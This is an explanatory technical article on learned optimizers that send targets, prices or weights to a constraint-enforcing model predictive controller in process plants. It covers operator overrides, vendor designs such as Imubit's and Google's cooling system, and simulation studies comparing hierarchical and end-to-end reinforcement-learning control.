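# Learned optimizers that set targets for a constraint-enforcing model predictive controller

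## The control layers of a plant and what an operator can override

Model predictive control (MPC) is a method of running an industrial process automatically. At regular intervals, a computer uses a model of the plant to predict how the process will respond over the coming minutes or hours. It calculates the best sequence of adjustments that keeps the process within its limits, makes only the first adjustment, and repeats the calculation when new measurements arrive. Shell Oil and ADERSA, another industrial group, independently developed the first versions in the 1970s. The textbook chapter *Model Predictive Control* (Seborg et al., 2011) cites a survey that counted over 4,500 applications by the end of 1999, most of them in oil refineries and petrochemical plants.

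In many plants, a separate optimizer computes the most profitable operating point and sends it as a set of targets to the MPC, which moves the plant towards them. Traditionally, that optimizer has solved equations for the plant at steady state. In many recent papers, and in some plants, a trained neural network either replaces those equations or chooses the targets directly, and the term "learned optimizer" covers both cases. Human operators can still intervene at any time. They can also restrict one part of the process while the optimizer keeps setting targets for the rest, but the effect of such a partial intervention is much less obvious.

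### A distillation column

A distillation column separates a liquid mixture by boiling point. The feed enters the vessel partway up. At the bottom, a heat exchanger called the reboiler uses steam to boil some of the liquid, and the vapour rises through a stack of trays. At the top, a condenser turns the vapour back into liquid. Part of that liquid leaves as the top product, and the rest, called the reflux, runs back down and washes the heavier component out of the rising vapour. More steam and more reflux give purer products but use more energy. Too much of both floods the column. The vapour then holds liquid up on the trays, the pressure drop across the column rises, and the separation collapses.

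Control engineers sort these quantities into two groups. Feed rate, reflux flow and steam flow are manipulated variables (MVs), which the controller can adjust directly. The purities of the two products and the pressure drop are controlled variables (CVs), which must reach a target or stay within limits. Typical limits are minimum and maximum flows, pressures, temperatures and compositions (Control Global, 2011).

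### The layers, from the valves up

The bottom layer consists of single-loop regulators, mostly PID controllers (proportional-integral-derivative, after the three terms in their formula). Each compares one measurement with one setpoint and moves one valve, acting within seconds. On the column, separate regulators hold the steam flow, the reflux flow, and the liquid level in the base.

The MPC sits above the regulators and typically runs every minute. It rarely moves a valve directly and instead sends setpoints to the regulators. Its advantage over them is that it handles all the interactions at once. For example, extra steam changes both purities and the pressure drop, and a regulator with one measurement and one valve cannot take that into account.

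An MPC usually solves a smaller problem, the target calculation, before it plans any moves. This calculation turns the requested targets into a steady state that the current limits allow. *A survey of industrial model predictive control technology* (Qin and Badgwell, 2003) reports this step in almost all the commercial products it examined. The calculation runs at every control cycle because a disturbance, or an operator's entry at the console, can change which steady states are reachable from one minute to the next.

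The next layer, real-time optimization (RTO), uses prices and a steady-state model of the unit to find the operating point that maximizes profit, and passes it to the MPC. Qin and Badgwell say the local optimizer runs once an hour, whereas *Machine Learning for Process Control of (Bio)Chemical Processes* (Himmel, Matschek and colleagues, 2023) gives a time scale of hours to a few days. Above RTO, plant-wide optimization runs about once a day and production scheduling works on a scale of weeks, according to *Economic Plantwide Control* (Skogestad, 2017).

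The layers respond to an override at different speeds. If an operator changes a limit at 10:05, the MPC uses the new limit in its next calculation at 10:06, while an hourly optimizer may leave its targets unchanged until 11:00. When an operator tightens a limit, it is also fairly likely that the optimizer had already set its targets at or near that limit, because the most profitable operating point of a process unit often lies where several limits meet. In Qin and Badgwell's account, the engineers who built one of the first MPC systems argued that steadier control earns little by itself, and that the money comes from moving the setpoint closer to a limit without crossing it.

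### The problem an MPC solves

Qin and Badgwell use one optimization problem to describe, approximately, all the products in their survey. In the simplified version below, y denotes the CVs, u denotes the MVs, j counts steps into the future, and a star marks a target.

```
minimize    Σ (j = 1 … P)     [ Q·(yⱼ − y*)²  +  T·sⱼ² ]
          + Σ (j = 0 … M−1)   [ R·(uⱼ − u*)²  +  S·(Δuⱼ)² ]

subject to  xⱼ = f(xⱼ₋₁, uⱼ₋₁),   yⱼ = g(xⱼ, uⱼ)     model
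            y_min − sⱼ ≤ yⱼ ≤ y_max + sⱼ,   sⱼ ≥ 0   CV limits
            u_min ≤ uⱼ ≤ u_max                       MV limits
            Δu_min ≤ Δuⱼ ≤ Δu_max                    limits on each move
```

In the model, x is the internal condition of the process. The function f gives the next condition from the present one and the MVs, and g gives the resulting CVs. Engineers usually obtain a linear model by moving each MV in a planned test and recording how the CVs respond. No model is exact, so most controllers add the latest difference between the measured and predicted values to every later prediction. The prediction horizon, P, is the number of steps ahead that the controller predicts. The control horizon, M, is the number of steps over which it may plan adjustments.

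The cost has four terms. The Q term penalizes distance between the CVs and their targets, and the R term does the same for the MVs. The S term penalizes the size of each move Δu, which discourages abrupt changes to the steam valve. The T term penalizes the slack s, the amount by which a CV exceeds its limit. With many variables, the weights Q, R, S and T become matrices, and their relative sizes determine the trade-offs among the four terms.

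Slack lets the controller find a solution when it cannot satisfy every limit. Suppose the top product may contain at most 1.0% impurity, and a heavier feed arrives while the steam flow is already at its maximum. The lowest impurity the column can now reach is 1.3%. If the impurity limit were hard, meaning that no solution may cross it, no set of moves would satisfy every limit. The problem would be infeasible, and the calculation would return no answer. With a soft limit, the slack is 0.3, the cost rises by T × 0.09, and the controller keeps running.

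In practice, limits on MVs are hard and limits on CVs are mostly soft. Every product in Qin and Badgwell's survey, which reflects practice around 2000, enforced hard MV limits. All but one used soft CV limits when planning moves. Three offered hard CV limits as an option, to be used with care because they can make the problem infeasible and even destabilize some processes. MV limits can be hard because the controller chooses variables such as the steam setpoint and can always keep them within their limits. A CV such as the impurity also depends on the feed's composition, which the column's controller can't set.

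The plant can settle beyond a soft limit, because the limit only marks where a penalty starts and other terms in the cost can outweigh that penalty. Suppose a single MV, u, has a target of 10, and a single CV that always equals u has a soft upper limit of 8. At steady state the cost is R(u − 10)² + T(u − 8)², which is smallest at u = (10R + 8T)/(R + T). The plant settles at 8.2 if T is nine times R, and at 8.02 if T is ninety-nine times R. For given weights, the overshoot is proportional to the distance between target and limit. One purpose of the target calculation is to prevent this overshoot by replacing the 10 with a reachable value before the controller plans its moves.

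Qin and Badgwell rank preventing limit violations as an MPC's first aim, ahead of reaching the optimal targets. A single weighted objective function only approximates that ranking, so some vendors solve a sequence of problems instead, starting with the most important controlled variables.

### Degrees of freedom

An MPC's degrees of freedom equal the number of MVs it can move minus the number of CVs it must hold at a fixed value. A CV that only has to stay within a range doesn't reduce this number until it reaches the edge of the range, after which it counts like a CV held at a fixed value.

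The column has three MVs. If the controller holds both purities at target, one degree of freedom is left over, and the optimizer can use it to raise the feed rate. Once the higher feed brings the pressure drop to its limit, there are three requirements for the three MVs, and no degree of freedom remains. If an operator then fixes the reflux flow, the controller has only two MVs left. It cannot meet all three requirements, and its weights or priorities determine which one it relaxes. Qin and Badgwell note that the numbers of MVs and requirements are rarely equal in real plants, and that they can change at any control cycle as valves reach their end stops, sensors fail and operators intervene.

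Counting the variables that remain is not enough, because they may be hard to control separately. Qin and Badgwell describe a simulation of a refinery's catalytic cracking unit in which an oxygen analyser fails and leaves the controller with two temperatures that respond to the MVs in nearly the same way. A supervisory routine detected the problem and kept only the more important temperature under control. With the routine off, the same failure produced erratic moves.

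### Learning to choose targets

Reinforcement learning trains a neural network by trial and error. At each step the network receives an observation, such as the column's temperatures, purities and the current steam price, and returns an action, here a set of targets. The plant, or a simulation of it, responds, and the network receives a reward, a number that might rise with product value and fall with energy use. The policy is the rule that maps observations to actions, and training adjusts the network to maximize the policy's expected total reward over time. *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025) describes the same scheme in control engineers' terms, with costs to minimize instead of rewards to maximize. An untrained policy makes bad choices, and a real column would take months to produce enough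 data to learn from, so most of the training happens in simulation. One method in the survey, for bioprocesses, trains the policy at length on an approximate model and then continues training on the real process.

Training of this kind does not by itself keep a plant within its limits. The usual framework for constrained reinforcement learning satisfies constraints only on average, which Bloor and colleagues consider insufficient for most engineering systems. Average purity can meet the specification even when some tanks do not. This has led to interest in putting an MPC below the learned policy. In one design they cite, the policy sets economic schedules and the MPC enforces the constraints.

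### What an operator can do to a running MPC

At every cycle, the controller determines which variables it can use before it optimizes. Under the usual rule, as given by Qin and Badgwell, it controls a CV if the measurement is good and the operator has enabled the CV. An MV must meet the same conditions, and the regulator beneath it must also be available. Most operator actions on a running MPC take effect through this check or through the limits in the problem above.

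The mildest intervention is to tighten a limit. For example, an operator who suspects that the reboiler is fouling might lower the maximum steam flow from 12 to 10 tonnes an hour. This changes one number in the controller's optimization problem, and the controller plans within the new limit from the next cycle.

The operator can go further and fix an MV, either by setting its upper and lower limits to the same value or by taking the regulator away from the MPC and running it by hand. In the second case the controller treats the MV as a measured disturbance, so it accounts for the effect of the reflux flow on the purities but can no longer change the flow.

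Taking a CV out of service has the opposite effect and gives the controller more freedom. When the operator disables the top-purity CV because its analyser has drifted, the purity's tracking term leaves the cost function and its limits leave the constraints. If the optimizer has been using extra steam and reflux to hold purity, the MPC may now cut both. Forbes, Patwardhan and colleagues (2015) warn in *Model Predictive Control in Industry* that dropping variables from a large controller makes unexpected MV movements relatively likely, because the controller re-optimizes with the variables that remain. They add that such moves may be correct or may be an unwanted effect of an unusual operating mode.

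Finally, the operator can switch the controller off. The regulators then normally hold their last setpoints, and the optimizer's targets no longer reach the plant. Forbes and colleagues describe operators who switch off the MPC whenever they do not understand a move, and who may leave it off for the rest of the shift. In their example, two steam pressures on a paper machine control the moisture of the paper at two points. A disturbance pushes both moistures off target, and the second steam pressure reaches its limit. Two separate regulators would return the first moisture to its setpoint and leave the second too high. The MPC instead drives the first moisture below its setpoint, because this brings the second closer to its own. To an operator used to single loops, this looks like an overreaction. An engineer can quickly explain the move when there are two variables, but explaining one is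 harder when the controller has dozens.

In a partial override, the operator uses any of the first three interventions while the optimizer stays on. The operator restricts or fixes some variables, or withdraws them from control, and the optimizer keeps setting targets for the rest. Switching off the MPC is a full override, which costs money but makes it clear that the operator is running the column.

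A partial override, which leaves the optimizer running, may not be safe. In the earlier example, the operator cut the steam limit to 10 tonnes an hour. Suppose the optimizer had chosen its feed rate and purities assuming a limit of 12. The MPC holds the steam at 10 but cannot also deliver the feed rate and the purities, so it falls short on one or the other, according to weights that an engineer may have tuned years earlier for a different situation. Unless someone has built a way to pass the new limit to the optimizer, it keeps sending the old targets. The MPC enforces the operator's limit regardless, but it also hides the conflict between the limit and the targets, so nobody notices until a purity drifts or the limit is lifted.

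## What a learned optimizer sends down to the controller

In the example of the reduced steam limit, the optimizer kept sending targets for feed rate and purities that the column could no longer meet together. Some other kinds of instruction let the MPC adapt to a new limit without an update from the optimizer.

*Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (Reiter, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025) calls an arrangement hierarchical when a neural network computes some of the MPC's parameters from the plant's current state and the MPC then solves its problem with them. Because the network finishes before the optimization starts, even a very nonlinear network doesn't make the MPC's problem harder to solve. The paper's table of methods that train a policy with an MPC inside it lists seventeen works, eleven of them hierarchical. Ten of those control vehicles, drones or robots,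 and one controls an evaporation process.

### Setpoints, targets, prices and increments

In a process plant, most of what a learned optimizer sends enters the MPC through the target calculation. A general form of that calculation is:

```
minimize    c·u_s + d·y_s + Q_s·(y_s − y_r)² + R_s·(u_s − u_r)²

subject to  y_s = G·u_s + b             steady-state model
            y_min ≤ y_s ≤ y_max         CV limits
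            u_min ≤ u_s ≤ u_max         MV limits
```

Here u_s and y_s are the steady state the MPC aims for, and u_r and y_r are the targets the optimizer requested. The coefficients c and d are prices, positive for costs and negative for revenue. G gives the long-run effect of each MV on each CV, and b corrects for disturbances. Controllers differ in which cost terms they include, and they usually soften the CV limits with slack, which the formula leaves out. The operator enters the limits, and the learned optimizer sets some of u_r, y_r, c and d.

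Suppose the column needs 0.2 tonnes of steam and a matching amount of reflux per tonne of feed to keep both products pure. The feed can range from 30 to 70 tonnes an hour. With a steam limit of 12 tonnes an hour, the column can process up to 60 tonnes of feed an hour, and after the operator cuts the limit to 10, it can process up to 50.

If the optimizer sends only setpoints for the two purities, it uses two of the column's three degrees of freedom and leaves the feed rate to the MPC. If the MPC's cost term rewards more feed, the MPC will run the feed at 60. When the steam limit drops, it reduces the feed to 50 and still delivers both purities, even if the optimizer has no information about the new limit. If the optimizer also sends a target for the pressure drop, the MPC has no degrees of freedom left, and it must miss at least one of the three targets when the steam limit drops.

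MV targets can fix the whole steady state. The optimizer sends a feed of 60, a steam flow of 12 and the matching reflux, and the MPC plans the path there, departing from the targets when a CV would otherwise leave its limits. After steam is cut to 10, the MPC settles at a feed of 50 and a steam flow of 10, with a target gap of 10 on the feed and 2 on the steam. This works only if the MPC has limits on the purities and penalizes violations of them heavily. If the engineers left the purities to the optimizer, the MPC has no constraint linking feed to steam. It then runs 60 tonnes of feed on 10 tonnes of steam, and the products go off specification even though the plant meets every limit in the controller.

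An optimizer that sends prices leaves the MPC the most freedom, because the MPC then chooses the operating point itself. Suppose a tonne of feed earns 5 before the cost of steam and uses 0.2 tonnes of steam, which costs 20 a tonne. Each tonne of feed then earns 5 − 0.2 × 20 = 1, so the MPC raises the feed until it runs out of steam, at 60 before the cut and 50 after it. The MPC lowers the feed at its next cycle after the cut, and there is no target gap because there is no target. But linear prices push the solution to a corner of the allowed region, and a small change in price can move it to a different corner. If the price of steam rises from 24 to 26, each tonne of feed loses 0.2 instead of earning 0.2, and the MPC drops to the minimum feed of 30. If the network's price for steam varied around 25, the MPC would keep switching the column between minimum and maximum feed.

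An upper layer that sets prices must also predict how the controller below will respond to them. *Dynamic Incentive Selection for Hierarchical Convex Model Predictive Control* (2025) describes an upper-level MPC that chooses incentives for several lower-level MPCs, using an explicit model of the optimization each one solves. A learned optimizer would have to learn their behaviour from experience.

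A network can also set the weights in the MPC's main problem, which has a less visible effect. In the earlier one-variable example, the target was 10 and the soft limit was 8, and the plant settled at 8.2 when the penalty for exceeding the limit was nine times the weight on the target. If a learned layer halves that penalty, the plant settles at 8.36, further past the soft limit even though the limit hasn't changed. The layer cannot push the plant past a hard MV limit this way.

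Bounded increments restrict the optimizer instead of the MPC. At each step the optimizer adds a correction a to the previous target, and the software cuts a off at ±δ:

```
y_r(new) = y_r(old) + a,    −δ ≤ a ≤ δ
```

The MPC has the same freedom as with ordinary setpoints or MV targets. If each output from the network can change the feed target by at most δ = 0.5 tonnes an hour, one bad output can do little damage. A long run of bad outputs can still move the target far, so the design also needs to limit the target's overall range. The limit on each change also slows good corrections. An optimizer that works in five-minute steps needs 20 steps, or 100 minutes, to lower the feed target from 60 to 50 tonnes an hour.

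Increments can also accumulate while the plant cannot follow them, which control engineers call windup. If the network keeps adding 0.5 to the feed target while the steam limit holds the feed at 50, the target reaches 66 within an hour. Once the operator lifts the limit, the MPC drives the feed toward 66. Adding the increment to the measured feed rate instead of the previous target prevents this.

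Reiter and colleagues also allow a network to set parameters in the MPC's constraints. In a plant, the learned layer could then change the same limits that the operator sets. The controller would reliably enforce the operator's limit only if it always applied the tighter of the two values.

### A fixed policy or a fresh optimization

A learned optimizer can compute its targets in two ways, and they differ in how they handle a limit that changes after training.

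```
fixed policy:       targets = π(o)

neural model        targets = the (u, y) with the highest profit
in an optimizer:              subject to y = N(u, o) and the current limits
```

The parameters of a policy π stay fixed after training, so its output depends only on the observation o. If o omits the steam limit, the policy returns the same targets whether the limit is 10 or 12.

In the alternative design, the network N only predicts how the plant will respond, and an optimization algorithm searches for the best targets each time. MathWorks' *Design Neural Network Predictive Controller in Simulink* describes the basic method, in which a network learns from recorded plant data to predict future outputs from past inputs and outputs, and an optimizer uses those predictions. Limits are set in the optimizer's problem, so when the operator lowers the steam flow limit from 12 to 10, the next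 search considers only flows up to 10, and N needs no retraining.

A policy can respond to a changed limit if its designers make the limit part of the observation and vary it during training. Bloor and colleagues describe a related technique, goal-conditioned reinforcement learning, which trains one policy to serve many setpoints. *How a learned controller differs from real-time optimization*, by Buenemann, describes the controllers that Imubit sells to refineries and chemical plants. Each controller acts on current prices and active constraints, and it trains on millions of simulations that combine different values of both. A policy trained with steam limits between 8 and 14 has some basis for responding to a limit of 10, but much less for responding to a limit of 5 or to a limit on a variable that the simulations never restricted.

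According to Imubit's documentation, *AI Process Optimization*, an operator can take a variable out of use in a running controller only if the controller was trained with that option. Otherwise the company has to retrain it. By contrast, an optimizer with a neural model accepts a new limit on any variable in its problem, including one that had no limit before.

Buenemann argues against solving an optimization at run time. She writes that a solver relies on its model's predictions being accurate, and can produce unexpected or wrong results when the model and the plant diverge. The concern is reasonable, because a search for the highest predicted profit tends to find places where the model overestimates profit. But Imubit's policy also learns in a neural simulation of the plant, so errors in that simulation can affect the policy too. An operator's new limit may also push the search into conditions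 that are rare in the plant's data, where N predicts poorly. The optimizer's targets will satisfy the limit but may still be bad.

The policy takes less computation because it needs one pass through a network. Reiter and colleagues point out that an optimization with a neural network inside it is highly nonlinear and possibly nonconvex, so it can be slow to solve and may have several local optima.

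Bloor and colleagues note that when a plant settles much faster than prices change, each choice is a separate steady-state problem, so there is no need to plan a sequence of targets. Reinforcement learning becomes useful when prices change about as fast as the plant settles, for instance when electricity prices change while the plant is still responding to the last target.

A target-setting policy can train with the MPC in place. In the scheme that Reiter and colleagues call "MPC as part of the environment", the policy's actions are the MPC's parameters, and the learning algorithm does not observe the MPC's moves. This avoids computing derivatives through the MPC's solver, but it can greatly enlarge the action space, and the algorithm has to estimate the effect of its parameters from samples. Exploration is also safer, because random noise added to a target passes through the MPC before it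 reaches the plant, whereas noise added after the MPC could take a valve outside its limits.

### Neighbouring designs

Several other combinations of learning and MPC look similar on a diagram but treat an operator's limit differently.

In the most direct arrangement, a network moves the valves or the regulators' setpoints, and no MPC runs. Engineers train some of these networks to imitate an existing MPC because a network responds much faster than a solver. Such a network approximates the MPC's moves but does not solve an optimization problem that includes the operator's limits, so changing a limit affects its output only if training covered the change.

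A safety filter keeps an MPC in place but gives it a narrower job. The network proposes a move at every cycle, and the MPC changes it only as far as safety requires. In a simple form, the filter solves:

```
minimize  (u₀ − a)²    subject to the model and the limits
```

where a is the network's proposed move and u₀ is the move the filter applies. With a steam limit of 10, a proposal of 11 becomes 10, and a proposal of 9.5 passes unchanged unless the filter predicts trouble later. An MPC that receives targets plans every move itself, so a poor target affects where the plant is heading but does not dictate the next change in steam. According to Reiter and colleagues, engineers usually add the filter after training, and a policy that never trained with it cannot be expected to perform optimally once it is there. They call it debatable whether training a policy for a filter works better than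 training the MPC directly.

A network can also add a correction to the moves of an existing controller. Reiter and colleagues warn that such a correction can make the combined action unsafe. Ravasio, Saccani and colleagues (2025) avoid this by using a base controller to keep the system within limits, inside a set of states that disturbances cannot push it out of, and a separate stable neural network to improve performance. They state that the limits hold even if training stops early. The result applies to plants that a particular class of recurrent neural networks can represent.

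The remaining design uses learning to tune parts of the MPC itself, such as its model, weights or constraints. *Reinforcement Learning based MPC with Neural Dynamical Models*, by Adhau, Gros and Skogestad, fits a recurrent neural network to plant measurements, uses it as the model in a nonlinear MPC, and then tunes the whole controller with reinforcement learning. *End-to-End Reinforcement Learning of Koopman Models for eNMPC* (2025) trains the model inside an economic MPC, which optimizes operating cost directly, for a simulated air separation plant. Bloor and colleagues cite another version, in which a reinforcement-learning agent keeps updating an economic MPC's model parameters as a catalyst loses activity.

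Tuning can resemble the price interface because in both, a learned process supplies numbers to the MPC's cost function. Reiter and colleagues distinguish them by whether the numbers depend on the plant's current state. They call an MPC parameterized if its learned weights are fixed, and hierarchical if a network recomputes the weights as the plant changes. They also warn that changing an MPC's model or constraints purely to improve performance sacrifices safety and makes the controller harder to explain.

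### How Imubit connects its controllers

Imubit, a vendor, has published the most detailed descriptions of learned target-setting in commercial plants, and most of what follows is its own account. Its patent *Controller training based on historical data* describes a network that learns to predict a plant's CVs from stored records. A second network then learns to control the plant, using the first as a simulator. The reward can penalize any CV or MV that exceeds its bounds, and the bounds can vary during training within ranges an operator specifies.

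In a trade magazine article for Imubit, *AI optimisation in closed-loop control*, Tan (2026) says the trained controllers generate new setpoints every few minutes. *AI Process Optimization* gives a typical interval of 2 to 10 minutes and says the optimizer must run more slowly than the control layer beneath it. An MPC that runs every minute would therefore complete two to ten calculations for each new target. If the trained controller takes the operator's limit as an input, a steam cut could change its targets within ten minutes.

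Imubit's material calls the MPC layer advanced process control (APC). The regulators run on the distributed control system (DCS). Where a plant already has an MPC, Imubit says its controller takes over key variables by writing external targets to the MPC. These targets pass through the target calculation, so the operator's hard MV limits apply whatever the network sends. In some plants, engineers also have to "shadow" some of the MPC's CVs in the learned controller, presumably so that it does not push towards limits it would otherwise not account for.

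Where there is no MPC, the learned controller writes directly to the DCS. If the plant needs the coordination an MPC would normally provide, Imubit builds smaller learned controllers for the lower-level problems and connects them to a higher-level one. The column in the patent fits this arrangement because its MVs are setpoints for top temperature, reboiler temperature and top pressure. The new controller writes these setpoints itself and replaces the plant's previous controller.

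Imubit's *What each plant automation layer does and where value leaks* presents the direct route as an advantage. It notes that RTO depends on the MPC to carry out its targets, whereas a learned controller can write to either layer and can work with an MPC that is degraded or partly switched off. This flexibility may well recover some profit in plants with neglected controllers. However, an operator relying on the MPC's limits cannot assume that the learned controller's commands go through the MPC just because the unit has one.

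On the direct route, the vendor's software has to enforce the constraints. *AI Process Optimization* says the controller is trained to stay within MV bounds and that separate logic blocks any setpoint outside them. If an MV is already out of bounds, the controller moves it back at a limited rate, and disengages if the variable cannot return within a set number of steps. The document also says that, to prevent windup, the controller holds a setpoint or moves it closer to the measured value once the gap between them passes a threshold. This kind of logic can keep a steam setpoint at or below 10, but it cannot keep an impurity within its limit, because nobody sets an impurity directly. That depends on what the network learned.

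A plant can mix the two routes. For example, the learned controller might write the setpoint directly to the reflux regulator while an MPC runs the rest of the column. For the MPC, this is the same as an operator controlling the reflux by hand. Imubit says that a plant's own control engineers manage how the network interacts with the MPC and the DCS, and that operators set the network's bounds in real time. The engineers need to record which route each variable takes because operators cannot infer it from the targets alone.

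Imubit's *Process control with AI, from APC to closed loop* recommends a trial period in advisory mode, in which operators compare the controller's recommended moves with their own decisions before it writes anything. The company claims over 100 closed-loop controllers in service. A 2025 account in PTQ, a refining trade magazine, describes a learned controller at the Big West refinery, an Imubit customer. The refinery used it on an overloaded debutaniser, a column that separates an olefin stream from the heavier gasoline material. The controller adjusted the reboiler duty and the temperature of the returning reflux, and the account credits it with a 2% increase in throughput. The account says the on-site controller is connected to the site's APC or DCS.

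### Google's data-centre cooling

*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a learned optimizer that Google put in charge of industrial equipment in 2018. The system reads thousands of sensors every five minutes. Neural networks predict how combinations of actions would affect future energy use, and the system selects the combination that uses the least energy while satisfying a set of safety constraints. Because the neural model is inside an optimizer, a constraint that operators add can apply to the next selection without retraining.

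The selected actions then go to the data centre, where the local control system checks them against its own constraints before carrying them out. This check can stop an instruction that breaks a limit, but unlike an MPC, it does not predict the plant's response or find the best alternative within the limit. In Google's design, a constraint violation triggers an automatic switch to a neutral state. Operators can also leave AI control at any time, after which conventional rules take over. The system also discards actions in which it has low confidence.

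MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) reports that the networks at first only made recommendations, which managers could accept or ignore, and that this version cut cooling energy use by around 40%. Gamble and Gao report average savings of about 30% under direct control, up from 12% at launch. They say Google kept the automatic system within a narrower operating range, giving up some savings to improve safety. All of these figures come from Google.

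In a later simulation, Wong, Dutta and colleagues (2022) trained reinforcement learning agents to switch a building's chillers on and off and to set their water temperatures. *Optimizing Industrial HVAC Systems with Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* describes the setup, in which the agents sent setpoints directly to PID loops, with no MPC. The reward penalized the agents for exceeding temperature limits. The researchers found that the best way to keep the building between 50 and 60 degrees Fahrenheit was to penalize temperatures outside a narrower band, from 53 to 57. An operator who later wanted a different range would probably have to retrain the agents, unless the limits had been among their inputs from the start.

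## Experiments with learned targets above an MPC

The chiller agents that Wong and colleagues trained had no MPC beneath them. Five studies from 2025 and 2026 give some idea of what changes when another controller sits between the learned agent and the system it controls. All five used simulations, and only two of them modeled a process plant.

### A production target for an air separation unit

In *Hierarchical RL-MPC for Demand Response Scheduling*, Bloor, Del Rio Chanona and Tsay (2025) simulated an air separation unit that makes high-purity nitrogen by liquefying air and distilling it. Such plants use a lot of electricity, but they can store liquid product, so they can produce more while power is cheap and draw on storage when it is expensive. The task was to minimize the electricity bill over a day of changing prices.

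The researchers trained two agents. The direct agent set four MVs itself: the flow through the main air compressor, the share of the feed sent to a turbine, the split of the nitrogen leaving the top of the column, and a drain flow at the reboiler. The hierarchical agent sent only a production rate target to a linear MPC, which calculated the moves and held three other CVs near their usual steady-state values.

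Both agents observed the same 17 numbers. Twelve were the electricity prices for the next 12 hours. The other five were the nitrogen's impurity, the temperature difference across the heat exchanger that joins the column's condenser to its reboiler, the amount of liquid in the tank, the flow into the tank, and the time of day. The price forecast was perfect, which is realistic for a plant that buys power at prices set the day before but optimistic for one that pays real-time prices.

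The limits were constant. Impurity had to stay below 1,500 parts per million, the temperature difference between 2 and 5 kelvin, and the tank's contents between 864,000 and 3,456,000 moles. The tank had to end the day at 1,728,000 moles, half its maximum, so that the next day would start with a reserve. The reward included a penalty for violating each limit, which grew with the size of the violation. It also included a penalty for the end-of-day requirement, which took effect part-way through the day.

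Each agent trained for 10,000 steps, or about 104 simulated days at 96 steps per day. The hierarchical agent converged after about 4,000 steps (roughly 42 days) and the direct agent after nearly 7,000 (roughly 73 days). Bloor and colleagues attribute the difference both to the MPC, which prevents many exploratory moves that would violate a limit, and to the hierarchical agent choosing one number instead of four. The experiment can't separate these effects, and an agent with a single output would probably learn faster even if the MPC ignored every limit.

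The researchers then ran each trained policy through one 24-hour period. Both cut power use when prices peaked. For the first ten hours, the direct agent held power between 0.300 and 0.330 megawatts although electricity was fairly cheap, so it built up too little stock. It then made large swings in power, and at hour 20 the temperature difference fell below its lower limit. The hierarchical agent built up stock early and stayed within the temperature limits all day. Both agents kept the impurity in range but missed the end-of-day tank level target, the direct agent by much more.

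The missed tank level is more informative about the layering than the temperature violation is. The MPC was there to follow the production target, and the requirement on the tank level many hours later seems to have been only a penalty in the hierarchical agent's reward. The agent therefore met the limits that the MPC was handling but missed one that it had to learn. Bloor and colleagues call the requirement artificial, because a fuller or emptier tank may be better depending on the next day's prices. But an operator who sets a minimum reserve for the next day would still want the plant to meet it.

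The test is narrow because it covers only one day with known prices. The researchers list random prices and different starting tank levels as future work. They also found some of the hierarchical agent's responses more aggressive than necessary, and suspect the MPC's tuning is the cause.

### Limits that appear only in the reward

In another study, the learned layer was responsible for all the temperature limits in the same way. *Reinforcement Learning Supervisory Control with Fuzzy-Logic Reward for Multistage Gas Compression* (Torraca Neto, Giraldo and colleagues, 2026) simulated an offshore platform where a membrane removes carbon dioxide from natural gas. Some compressors export the treated gas, and others compress the carbon dioxide for reinjection into the reservoir. The compressor trains share pipework, so a change in one disturbs the rest.

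The learned agent adjusted five setpoints (one bypass flow and four pressures) in bounded increments. It sat above ordinary PI loops (PID controllers without the derivative term) and the existing protection against surge, a damaging flow reversal inside a compressor. There was no MPC to enforce limits. The agent observed 28 values, including pressures, flows, recycle rates and two discharge temperatures. The temperature limits, such as 420 kelvin at the third carbon dioxide stage, were constants in the reward, and penalties rose steeply a few degrees past each limit.

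In the test, the flow into the platform rose suddenly by 20 kg/s at 400 seconds, which was later than any point in the agent's 300-second training episodes. Compared with PI loops at fixed setpoints, the learned layer cut total tracking error by about 54%, and cut a measure that weights later deviations more heavily by about 56%. Fixed setpoints are a weak baseline for a load increase of this size because an operator would normally start adjusting them.

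The researchers also ran a nonlinear MPC that chose the same five increments as the learned layer, using the same objective. It simulated 16 candidate sequences at a time and picked from the best. Both methods settled at similar operating points. The learned layer needed far less computation, but it made more aggressive moves at first and exceeded the temperature limits more often, especially at the third carbon dioxide stage. Torraca Neto and colleagues conclude that the design still needs additional safety mechanisms. Because the nonlinear MPC shared the learned layer's objective, it probably also treated the temperature limits as penalties. If so, its violations were smaller because it looked ahead at each decision, not because it enforced hard limits.

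Suppose an operator on this platform wants to keep the third stage below 410 kelvin because a seal is wearing. In the design that Torraca Neto and colleagues tested, the 420 kelvin limit is part of the training reward, and the PI loops regulate pressures and flows, so changing the limit to 410 would not affect what the running controller does.

### Sending targets or correcting actions

The air separation study compares an agent above an MPC with an agent that has no MPC, but it does not test the safety filter. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Low-Level MPC for Multi-Agent Control* (Studt and Schildbach, 2025) tested all three arrangements, though on a pursuit game rather than a plant.

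Two predators chase three prey inside a circle of radius 20 metres. The prey are faster (2.5 metres a second against 1.5), so the predators have to cooperate. In the target-setting version, each predator's policy picks one prey and a point within 10 metres of it, and an MPC plans five one-second steps towards that point. In the end-to-end version, the policy chooses the predator's acceleration directly. In the filter version, the policy also chooses the acceleration, and an MPC changes it as little as the constraints allow.

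The controller treated the speed and acceleration limits as hard constraints and the safety distances (3.5 metres between predators and 2.5 metres from obstacles) as soft ones, with a penalty that grew with the fourth power of the slack. The reward was a small penalty for each step of the chase. Each method trained for 20 million steps in each of three layouts: an open area, an area with three obstacles, and that same area with any collision ending the episode at the maximum penalty. The results below come from 1,000 test episodes per method.

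| Layout | Measure | Targets above MPC | End-to-end | MPC corrects actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | All prey caught | 100% | 98.89% | 98.76% |
| | Average steps to catch all | 65.02 | 98.45 | 96.21 |
| Obstacles | All prey caught | 99.98% | 81.41% | 93.13% |
| | Average steps to catch all | 75.18 | 194.7 | 171.8 |
| Obstacles, collisions end the episode | All prey caught | 99.4% | 0.8% | 96.57% |
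| | Average steps to catch all | 75.25 | – | 144.7 |
| | Collisions per 1,000 episodes | 6 | 986 | 6 |

In the third layout, the two versions with an MPC each had six collisions in 1,000 episodes. Enforcing the distances with an MPC reduced collisions equally well whether the MPC followed targets or corrected actions. With targets, the predators caught the prey in about half the time, and training took 2.3 million steps on average to reach 80% of its final reward, compared with 4.0 million for the filter and 7.1 million for end-to-end training.

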